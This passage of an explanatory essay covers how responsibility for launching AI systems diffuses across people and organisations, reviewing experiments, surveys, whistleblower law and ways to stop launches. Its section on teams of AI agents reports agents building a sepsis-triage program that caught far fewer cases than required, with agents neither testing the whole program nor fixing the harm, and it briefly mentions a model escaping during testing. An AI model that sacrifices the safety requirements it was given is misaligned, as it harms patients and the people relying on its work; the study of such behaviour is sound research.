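Such a belief can be accurate. Someone in a group of eight saves the eight mice by refusing only if the other seven people also refuse. If each of them has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven do is 1 in 128. Refusing the money then saves an average of 0.06 mice, compared with one mouse for someone deciding alone.

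However, someone who expects the others to refuse has more reason to refuse in a group than alone. If each of the other seven has a 90% chance of refusing, there is a 48% chance that they all do, and a refusal saves 3.8 mice on average. So pessimism can lead a group to cause harm, with each member agreeing because they expect the others to agree.

How often a refusal matters also depends on the voting rule. For example, five people might vote at the same time on the hiring tool, each with an 80% chance of approving it.

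| Rule for launching | Chance that one person's refusal decides the outcome |
|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 0.2% |
| A majority must approve | 15% |
| All five must approve | 41% |

Falk and colleagues studied the first rule, the one most likely to make people feel powerless. A company that requires five approvals formally uses the third rule. But if everyone knows that a senior executive will reverse any refusal, refusing may have almost no chance of changing the outcome.

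Managers can also speak before the vote, which the participants in the mouse experiment could not do. A manager whose refusal wouldn't stop the launch alone may still persuade colleagues who have the same doubts. Managers who stay silent because they assume the others would launch anyway never find out whether they were right.

### Why the reason matters

People who share a decision may accept more risk because they feel less responsible, because they expect less blame, or because they think their own vote changes nothing. Most real decisions probably involve more than one of these reasons, but different changes would affect each one.

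Bartling and Fischbacher's comparison isolates the second reason well, since the only difference was whether recipients could punish. If managers mainly want to avoid blame, a company could record who approved each launch and what they had read beforehand. That would do little for a manager who thinks the launch is inevitable, though a real veto might help. Neither measure would necessarily help someone who has a veto and expects to answer for the decision, but still feels that it belongs to the legal department.

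This last kind of detachment is hard to measure because it doesn't have to depend on anyone finding out. Bartling and Fischbacher's results contain a hint of it. Six of the 35 first players delegated even though nobody could punish them and choosing the unfair split themselves would have earned them more on average. They may have wanted someone else to make an unpleasant choice, but six people is not much evidence.

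Darley and Latané suggested another reason, that their students may have thought somebody else was already getting help. This is easy to confuse with the belief that one's vote changes nothing, but someone who thinks help is coming expects the harm to be prevented, while a participant in the mouse experiment may have expected that nobody could prevent it. Reviewers need better information if they assume that the lawyers have dealt with the bias, and more power if they assume that the executives won't listen.

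These reasons are difficult to separate afterwards. Scott Morrison told the Robodebt Royal Commission that he had been satisfied the department had done its job. He might have been describing how he felt at the time or avoiding blame at the hearing, and no experiment can settle which.

### A mathematical result about shared decisions

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that, for one class of decision procedures and one definition of responsibility, the only way to avoid diffusion of responsibility is to name one person who decides.

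They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it no matter what the others did. A procedure allows diffusion if it can lead to an outcome for which at least two people are responsible. Their proof covers procedures in which people act in turn and know all the earlier choices.

Suppose a reviewer, a manager and an executive must each approve the hiring tool, one after another. Any of them can stop the launch by refusing. If the tool launches, all three are responsible, so the procedure allows diffusion of responsibility.

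Now consider a different procedure, adapted from an example that Naumov and Tao give:

1. The manager sends the tool either to the executive or to the reviewer.
2. The reviewer can't approve or reject it, but can return it to the manager or pass it on to the executive.
3. Whoever receives the tool for the final decision approves or rejects it alone.

If the reviewer returns the tool and the manager launches it, only the manager could have guaranteed a different outcome. The reviewer could have sent it to the executive, but the executive might have launched it too. Every other route also ends with one person in full control of the outcome. Naumov and Tao call this an "elected dictatorship" because the participants' choices determine who that person is.

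They prove that every procedure without diffusion must take this form. With only two people, such as the manager and the client, one of them must have complete power from the start.

The definition leaves out much of what people usually mean by responsibility, including what each person knew, any advice or pressure, and how hard it would have been to refuse. Under this definition, a reviewer who finds the 74%, keeps quiet and returns the tool to a reckless manager is not responsible for the launch, while a manager who never saw the test result is. An engineer who misleads the person with the final say isn't responsible either, because the engineer has no formal power over the decision.

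Naumov and Tao point out that a majority vote by secret paper ballot has neither a dictator nor diffusion, which is why their proof excludes it. If three people vote in secret and all approve the tool, none of them could have prevented the launch alone, so nobody counts as responsible. The same is true of everyone who took the money in Falk and colleagues' groups of eight. A procedure can therefore have no diffusion in the mathematical sense even when its participants feel hardly responsible.

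The result also doesn't show whether one decision-maker is safer than several. If one person would stop a harmful launch half the time, three such people, deciding independently and each holding a veto, would stop it 88% of the time. One person would be safer only if sharing the decision cut each person's chance of refusing from 50% to below about 20%. In Darley and Latané's experiment, each listener's chance of helping fell from 85% to 31%, which was roughly enough to cancel the advantage of having five listeners instead of one. Nobody has measured this drop among people who approve AI systems.

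### Does responsibility shift to the machine?

When an AI system helps to make a decision, people can also try to blame the system. *Blame the machine?* reported an experiment on whether 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany would use an algorithm to avoid an unpleasant choice. Participants imagined deciding which employees to promote or dismiss, and could leave the decision to an algorithm. They showed some tendency to delegate dismissals more than promotions, but this depended on whether they had been able to test the algorithm first and how much they trusted it. Overall, distrust of algorithms had more influence than the wish to avoid blame.

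People may react differently if their employer treats the AI system as a colleague. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% worked for employers that list AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) on their organisation or workflow charts.

About a week later, many of the same managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed results from 813 of them. The managers had 20 minutes to find errors that the researchers had planted in five job descriptions or budget documents. Everyone in the same field received the same drafts. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had produced them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

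The label had no statistically significant effect on the managers as a whole. It did make a difference in organisations that already list AI agents on their charts:

| Result in these organisations | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the manager's review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Managers who asked for an additional review | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
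| Accountability managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Managers checked the same work less accurately when they thought an AI employee had written it, and they held themselves less accountable for it. The AI system can't lose its job or pay compensation, so there may be nobody to bear the accountability they shifted to it.

The extra requests for review are harder to interpret. Wiles and colleagues paid managers who requested another review after missing more than half of the errors, and penalised unnecessary requests, so managers who had done a poor job were right to ask for help. In a real company, the same request could be sensible caution or a way to pass the decision to somebody else.

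The result also depends on a small part of the sample. If 23% of the 813 managers worked for organisations with AI agents on their organisation charts, fewer than 190 people were divided among the three labels. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign the organisations, and those with AI agents on their charts tended to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. The researchers found no sign that company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern. The managers were correcting documents rather than deciding whether to approve an AI system, but a manager who trusts an AI employee's test report too easily could miss the warning in it.

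Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the opposite. In four experiments, 1,801 online participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some customers. They weren't told which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between a human and a teammate, who was either another person or an AI system.

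Participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI. In one experiment, participants who imagined being on the team assigned themselves 59 out of 100 points of responsibility if they worked with an AI, compared with 48 if they worked with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that this is because people see an AI as less free to make its own choices. Participants' ratings of the AI's autonomy in another experiment supported this explanation, but accounted for only part of the effect.

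Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Wiles and colleagues' experiment also included a human employee, which allows a more direct comparison of the findings. The table shows roughly how much accountability managers assigned themselves under each label.

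| Organisation | "AI tool" | "AI employee" | "Human employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents on its charts | 62% | 62% | 56% |
| AI agents on its charts | 51% | 42% | 57% |

In organisations without AI agents on their organisation charts, managers took 6 points more accountability with an AI employee than with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but this 6-point gap could be due to chance. In organisations with AI agents on their charts, managers took about 15 points less accountability with an AI employee than with a human one.

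Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation could account for the results in both rows. If people hold an AI less responsible because it seems to have little freedom, then giving it a name, a role and a place on the org chart might make it seem freer and lead people to hold it more responsible. The researchers also suggest that their effect might reverse when an AI has broad authority. Wiles and colleagues did not measure how autonomous the AI seemed, so this explanation is untested.

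People may also hold someone more responsible without punishing them more. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could spend money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. Participants considered people who had followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but punished both groups about equally.

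The content of the advice affected punishment more than its source did. People who followed selfish advice were punished less than people who received no advice, and people who ignored advice to be generous were punished more. If the same holds in companies, a manager who launches a harmful system will be punished less if a risk assessment, written by a person or an AI, was favourable, and more if the manager overrode an unfavourable one. This gives managers a reason to heed warnings, but also to avoid receiving them.

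### Teams made up of AI agents

Companies can also divide work among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which one agent managed eight others that wrote code. All of them ran on the same AI model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but doing both was impossible.

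The teams' programs usually sacrificed more safety than single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the two least capable ones. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

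To find out whether diffusion of responsibility was the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, teams scored 24 points lower than single agents on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. The connection was much weaker in the news task.

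This test is useful, but the 84% figure probably overstates the strength of its evidence. The model that read the transcripts already had access to each program's results, which could have influenced what it recorded, although its instructions required it to support its answers with quotations. More than half of the reduction came from whether an agent had tried to fix the harm, and such attempts are likely to make a program safer. The agents in a team also had narrow assignments, so an agent that never tested the whole program may have been following its instructions rather than leaving the job to someone else.

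The researchers also changed how the teams worked, which provides more direct evidence than the transcripts. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, allow it to change any part of the program, and give the whole team a written description of what a safe system had to do. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. All the teams they tested used Anthropic's models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

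## Who inside a company can stop a launch?

Srinivasan and colleagues found that their teams of AI agents worked most safely when one agent was in charge of safety and could change any part of the program. In a company, it is often hard to find anyone with that much authority over a launch. Engineers and ethics staff tend to think the product manager has it, because the product manager sets the team's priorities and gets the product ready for customers. Product managers tend to think someone above them has it.

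### Product managers as guardrails

The main finding of *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* is that product managers describe their role differently from how other staff do. In earlier studies, other staff described them as gatekeepers, who use their own judgement to decide whether a product goes out. The product managers themselves mostly described the work of a guardrail, which is to keep the product within standards that senior managers have set. For the paper, Genevieve Smith, Natalia Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs.

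One reason was uncertainty. In the survey, 77% said that they or their team lacked clarity about what responsible use of generative AI looks like. Many build on models from other companies, which disclose little about the training, and one interviewee said that people who ship AI products often don't know what to test or why. The 77% may be slightly off, because 27% of the same people ticked "none" when asked about challenges. The two shares total 104%, so either some people ticked both or one figure is wrong.

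Some interviewees, mostly at larger companies, assumed that another team had dealt with the risks. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Incentives also discouraged people from stopping launches. Another interviewee said that promotions depend on shipping products, and that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to move forward is "a disaster for the company". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as a challenge.

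Product managers have a reason to play down their power when a researcher asks who is responsible, and nobody observed their decisions. They may also influence a launch more than they think. A manager who schedules a bias fix for after the release has made a decision about the launch, even if a director signs the approval.

### What "fourteen times" measures

The survey also asked which of eight practices people had adopted.

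| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about a model's limitations | 38.3% |
| Documenting data or models | 30.7% |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its faults) | 14.2% |

People whose leaders had expressed commitment to responsible AI were more likely to report each of these eight practices, as were people whose employers had written principles or a policy on generative AI. Clear incentives were associated with six of the practices, but not with data privacy or documentation, which one person can often do without asking anybody.

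According to the abstract, leadership commitment and principles make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". But the figure of fourteen describes only the link between having a written policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. It is also an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25.

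Suppose that 40% of respondents worked under a policy, and that 31% of them did adversarial testing, compared with 3% of everyone else. These invented figures match the 14.2% in the table and give an odds ratio of about 14, but people with a policy would be only about ten times as likely to test. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of likelihoods is larger for common practices. Written principles were most strongly linked to training, with an odds ratio of about 7, but that could mean a rise from 25% to 70%, which is less than a threefold increase. Only about 43 people did any adversarial testing, so a few different answers could also have changed the odds ratio of 14 a lot.

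Even a precise figure wouldn't show that the policy caused the testing. A company that already attacks its own systems may write a policy to describe what it does. A worried chief executive may also order both at once, and Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that companies may adopt policies and tests together. The same person also reported both the policy and the practice, and someone who cares about the subject is more likely to know that a policy exists and to report more practices than a less interested colleague at the same company. The researchers adjusted for company size and industry, which addresses some of these problems but not the chief executive's influence or the differences between respondents. A company could find out more by introducing a policy in randomly chosen teams first and comparing their testing with that of other teams.

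The survey provides little evidence about launches. It included no question about whether anyone had delayed or stopped one, only about half of the respondents were product managers, and the questions covered everyday chatbot use as well as new products. Google funded the research.

### Policies that change no launch

Several interviewees described a gap between their company's published principles and its work. Sociologists call a lasting gap between policy and practice "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 that it can arise without anyone lying, when organisations adopt the formal structures that outsiders expect but keep them separate from daily work so that neither disrupts the other.

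The company with the hiring tool might publish a principle that its products treat people fairly. Its risk register, a list of known risks and the people responsible for them, includes the entry "bias in pass rates, amber, product team". A review board meets once a month and considers the tool three weeks after the sales team has promised clients a date. The board recommends more testing, and the manager records the recommendation. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the tool still launches on time, as it would have without the procedure.

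Outsiders who see the principle, the register and the board's minutes can't tell this company from one where the board matters. They would need to know how many launches changed after a review. In *Who Can Say No?*, an essay on who controls advanced AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that companies publish this number, which they consider more informative than the number of launches stopped. A low number would still be ambiguous, because teams that expect a strict review may fix their products beforehand.

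Decoupling can start with leaders who want the reputation a policy brings without the delay it causes, or with staff who lack the time, tools or instructions to carry the policy out. Smith and colleagues review earlier research which found that closing the gap between policy and practice usually takes outside pressure, such as regulation or public scrutiny, or real commitment from senior managers. They also cite a 2022 study of German start-ups by Mona Sloane and Janina Zakrzewski, in which ethical practices took hold when people treated them as both an individual and a shared responsibility. These firms could draw on a tradition of group decisions, so sharing a decision doesn't always weaken it.

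Public documents give some idea of how vague corporate commitments can be. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the websites and reports of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Yet 71 of the largest 100 reported measures against AI risks. Since only 68 had acknowledged a risk, at least three reported measures without acknowledging any of the 24 risks. The others rarely connected a measure to a particular risk. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition might lead companies to deploy AI at the expense of safety.

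The study measured what companies publish, and a company may manage a risk carefully without mentioning it. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they weren't listed on a stock exchange. The researchers invited 178 companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied. Saeri and colleagues therefore can't show how common decoupling is, but they do show that a regulator or investor trying to detect it would find little published evidence.

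### Ethics staff and engineers without a veto

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Sanna Ali and colleagues, describes decoupling from the viewpoint of the people companies hire to prevent it. These companies organised work around product launches, so ethics staff had to fit their work into a schedule set by others. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and fairness is harder to measure than sales. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. An ethics worker might spend months persuading a product manager to test for bias, then have to start again with the manager's successor.

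Staff who raised ethical concerns had no formal power, so they bargained, asking product managers for resources and presenting ethical changes as improvements to the product. This can work well when, for example, a fairer hiring tool also finds better applicants, but it helps little when the fix delays the launch and clients haven't complained. Ali and colleagues found that raising a concern was especially risky for staff from marginalised backgrounds.

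Engineers seem to have more leverage, because companies need them to build the product. But *It's about power* (2023), by David Widder and colleagues, found that even relatively powerful software engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, which ranged from bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. They feared for their jobs, and their employers rewarded other things. The paper, based on a survey of 115 people and 21 interviews, concludes that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems isn't enough, and that they need collective power to act on them.

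Both studies rely on the accounts of people who had concerns. A manager who had listened to the same engineer might say that the concern was minor, or that the team had dealt with it. The studies are therefore better evidence of who holds power than of whether the concerns were justified.

### How a warning gets softer on the way up

Someone who can't stop a launch can still warn a person who can, but people dislike delivering bad news. In an experiment that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970, participants learned that another participant should phone home to hear either good or bad news. They were more likely to pass on the whole message when the news was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The participants hadn't caused the bad news and had nothing to fear from it, whereas a product manager who reports a failed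 test to a director may have reason to fear both blame and a missed bonus.

Similarly, Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers in 2007 and estimated that the managers biased their status reports 60% of the time, and were twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse. The estimate relies on the managers' own accounts, so the true rate may be higher.

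In 2007, Keil, Ghiyoung Im and Magnus Mähring tested whether people are more willing to report bad news when they can blame someone else. Participants in the United States and South Korea played someone who knew that a software project was in trouble. In some versions, they could blame an outside supplier. This made the American participants significantly more willing to report the problem, but had no significant effect on the South Koreans. So at least some people keep quiet to protect themselves, and how much they do so may depend on their culture. However, the project was imaginary, and the bad news was about the project itself. A biased hiring tool may be on time and within budget, which makes its bias easier to leave out of a report.

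A warning can get weaker as it moves up a company, even if nobody lies. For example, an engineer might find that an AI tool rejects Black applicants more than three times as often as white ones. The reviewers write that it fails the four-fifths test. The product manager reports "some fairness findings, fix planned", the director marks the project amber, and the executive hears that the launch is on track. If each of four people passes on a serious warning intact 80% of the time, it reaches the top intact only 41% of the time.

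In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a shorter route for urgent messages in a future government project to build AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Her example is a system that the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence, which within a year cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also add a channel for dissent in which somebody must resolve the complaint as well as receive it, and a representative who speaks for the employee so that the employee can stay anonymous.

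Delivering warnings faster wouldn't solve the whole problem. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring had emailed top executives directly, and the reply was about the release schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that members of Congress later complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about the attack on Hugging Face. It also reports that OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the attack, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what to look for, so they probably did better than monitors built in response to the emails would have. Still, the result suggests that the two employees were asking for something useful.

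### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

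The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also worried the company might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denied.

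Twenty House Democrats gave more details in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October. According to Constantin's summary of the letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

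OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly bugged an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages are consistent with an attempt to hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Outsiders haven't seen the messages, and some may no longer exist.

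None of the three has said that they tried to stop a particular launch, but the researchers fear that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, have made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because colleagues can't check the evidence and may decide that contact with outside safety researchers is dangerous. If ten people know about a fault and each has a 20% chance of raising it, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. If a dismissal halves each person's chance, this falls to 65%. Nobody has measured whether anything like this happened at OpenAI.

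### What whistleblower law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has forbidden developers of the most powerful AI models to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They can also report violations of the act itself.

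The second ground may be more useful when managers override a warning. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee who reports that managers launched a model in breach of the framework doesn't have to show that a catastrophe was likely. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

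The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. METR, Greenblatt and journalists aren't on that list. Whether the act could help the three researchers depends on what else they reported, to whom, and why OpenAI fired them.

This act wouldn't protect a reviewer at the hiring-tool company, because the company doesn't build the most powerful models and its tool's bias doesn't threaten lives. She could rely on an older Californian law that protects employees who tell the authorities or a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal. Racial discrimination in hiring would qualify. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report inside the company or to a public authority, with stricter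 conditions for people who go to the press.

The largest gap concerns conduct that is dangerous but legal. American law already protects some employees of government contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", but an engineer who sees an odd test result can rarely be that definite. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. All these laws protect the employee but do not stop the launch, so an executive can read the employee's report and still release the model.

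### Four ways to stop a launch

A company can let warnings influence a launch in several ways. It can have reviewers only advise, as OpenAI's internal advisory group does, and leave the decision to the manager. It can require sign-off from several functions, such as legal, security and product. It can also give one named reviewer a veto, or let any worker stop the launch.

The 100 invented systems from the first section, 10 of them harmful, give a rough comparison of these arrangements. As before, a reviewer flags 90% of harmful systems and 20% of harmless ones. Under advice only, the manager heeds 15 of the 27 flags. Under sign-off, three functions judge each system independently, each as accurately as the reviewer. Under the last arrangement, each of 50 workers has a 5% chance of stopping a harmful system and a 1% chance of stopping a harmless one.

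| Who can stop a launch | Harmful systems stopped (of 10) | Harmless systems stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the manager, on advice | 5 | 10 |
| One reviewer with a veto | 9 | 18 |
| Any of three functions | 10 | 44 |
| Any of 50 workers | 9 | 36 |

Requiring three sign-offs stops about one more harmful system than a single veto does, but it also blocks 26 more harmless ones. If a stopped system never launches, the extra sign-offs are worthwhile only when the damage from a harmful system is more than 27 times the benefit of a launch. That may be true of a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but it is unlikely to be true of a program that schedules deliveries.

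Evidence from other industries suggests that arrangements often work differently in practice from what is in the table. Advice can be powerful if the person receiving it has no stake in the launch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside experts to vote on some drugs and medical devices, and can ignore their votes. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the agency went against 22% of the experts' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was usually stricter than the experts when it did. The FDA earns nothing from drug sales, and anyone can compare its decision with the vote. A product manager, by contrast, may get a bonus for launching and receive the advice in a confidential memo that outsiders can't check against the decision.

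When a launch needs several sign-offs, the later reviewers may only confirm what the earlier ones did. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children in an Australian hospital. For many drugs the rules required a second nurse to check the dose, but the two nurses almost never checked it independently. Doses that received the compulsory check were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses that missed it. The comparison is weak because nurses skipped few of these checks, but the finding is consistent with the case of the product manager who trusted that his colleagues had approved everything. If three functions all read the same summary, they would stop the same 9 harmful systems and 18 harmless ones as a single reviewer, and take longer to do it.

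People who can stop a launch can be pressured into allowing it. NASA was not prepared to launch Challenger over the objection of the company that made its boosters, so that company had something close to a veto. NASA's managers challenged the objection until the company's managers withdrew it. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the poll before a rocket launch, in which one "no-go" stops the launch and nobody has to win an argument. Challenger shows that the argument can take place before the poll. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch to challenge the decision. The boosters' manufacturer did not have that independence because it had a contract to protect.

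The best-known example of giving any worker the right to stop production is the cord above Toyota's assembly lines. Pulling it calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. In a 1992 case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of these pulls stopped the line. Most pulls disrupt production very little, so workers can pull the cord without being sure there is a problem.

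A similar quick check would change the last row of the table. Suppose somebody examines each stopped system within a day, and clears 80% of the harmless ones and, by mistake, 10% of the harmful ones. The company then blocks about 8 harmful systems and 7 harmless ones. Compared with the veto, this check results in far fewer false stops but one more harmful launch, and it also causes 45 short delays.

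Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig also had the authority to stop unsafe work. In April 2010 the crew saw abnormal readings in a pressure test, accepted a mistaken explanation for them and carried on. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died. The right to stop work doesn't help people who don't recognise the danger. This could be a serious limit for AI, because a Toyota worker can see a badly fitted door, but nobody can tell from a single rejected application that a hiring tool is biased.

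People may also recognise the danger and still obey. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" phone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade such orders by phone, but 21 of the nurses were about to give the drug when a researcher stepped in. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar order in 1977, but this time the nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 obeyed. Both experiments were small, but they took place at work with nurses who believed that the patient was real. A right to stop a launch might be more useful if the company also showed the test results to several people and let them talk to each other.

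Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the power to stop a launch as "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. They propose that companies test it in front of independent observers, as they would a fire alarm. They argue for these tests without comparing companies that run them with companies that don't.

The consequences of a false stop also depend on what happens to the person responsible. If a company blames its reviewer for every harmful launch but never for a needless delay, the reviewer will block too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They want any later inquiry to judge the decision by what people knew and wrote down at the time. Hastings-Woodhouse would make stops rarer by setting two thresholds. Staff would have to report a worrying ability in a model well before it was dangerous enough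 to halt the work.

Companies can also limit some launches instead of stopping them completely. The hiring tool could go to one client for a month, with a recruiter reading every rejected application while the reviewers compare pass rates. If the warning turned out to be a false alarm, the company would lose a month of sales from its other clients. This doesn't work for a model that might escape during testing, since the harm could come before the launch.

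## Which kinds of warning and risk score change the decision?

Someone with the power to stop a launch still needs a reason to stop it. Domin and Klawitter's experiment suggests that a warning with a score and a fixed limit is slightly more persuasive than one in words alone. Other features of a warning may matter more, such as whether it describes what will happen if the company doesn't launch.

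### Warnings that leave out the alternative

*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) reports two experiments, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants imagined being executives deciding whether to adopt an AI system. In one case, a technology company's software scored job applications, and 71% of the people it recommended for technical jobs were men. In the other, a bank's software charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly more interest than white borrowers.

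These gaps came from studies of real hiring and lending. In both studies, the existing process had produced a larger gap than the algorithm. A third of participants saw the figures for the existing process, a third could click to see them, and the rest read nothing about it.

Participants in the first experiment judged one case, read one of two articles or nothing, and then judged the other case. One article, from Fortune, argued that nobody can fully remove bias from AI. The other, from Harvard Business Review, argued that algorithms can be worth using if they are less biased than people. The table shows how much each kind of information changed participants' recommendations to adopt the AI, compared with people who didn't receive it.

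| Information | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Article saying that bias is inescapable | −0.28 |
| Article comparing AI with human decisions | +0.19 |
| Figures for the existing process, first experiment | +0.65 |
| Figures for the existing process, second experiment | +0.55 |

The effect of +0.19 is only borderline statistically significant, but the gap of 0.47 between the two articles is very unlikely to be due to chance. The article about inescapable bias had about as large an effect as Domin and Klawitter's risk score, although it contained no information about the system. The figures for the existing process had about twice as large an effect, and letting people click to see them worked about as well as showing them to everyone.

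A warning can therefore lead managers to choose the more biased option. Suppose the supermarket chain's own recruiters pass 90% of white applicants and 54% of Black applicants, a ratio of 60%, but nobody has measured that. Out of 1,000 Black applicants, the hiring tool passes 670 and the recruiters pass 540. If a manager rejects the tool because of its 74% ratio, 130 fewer Black applicants get an interview, even though the warning was accurate.

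Fear of lawsuits may make this mistake more likely. People who had read that bias is inescapable thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely, although this effect was also borderline. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit than an algorithm's. Going back to human recruiters may therefore protect a company from lawsuits without making its hiring fairer.

Reviewers could avoid the problem by testing the existing process as well as the new tool. But a manager who wants to launch the tool could choose an unusually careless group of recruiters for the comparison. A tool can also do more damage than equally biased recruiters if many employers use it, because the same applicants may then be rejected by all of them. The figures in the experiments always favoured the AI, so it is unclear whether managers would respond as strongly to figures that favoured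 people.

Participants also became more willing to adopt the AI when they imagined that engineers would spend six months working on its fairness. Among people who had read neither article, this raised recommendations by about 0.27 standard deviations, even though they had no evidence that the work would succeed. Everyone answered this question last, so some may have felt that they were supposed to change their answer. Still, a manager's promise to fix a fault later may reduce resistance more than it should.

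### Expert reports with and without mathematics

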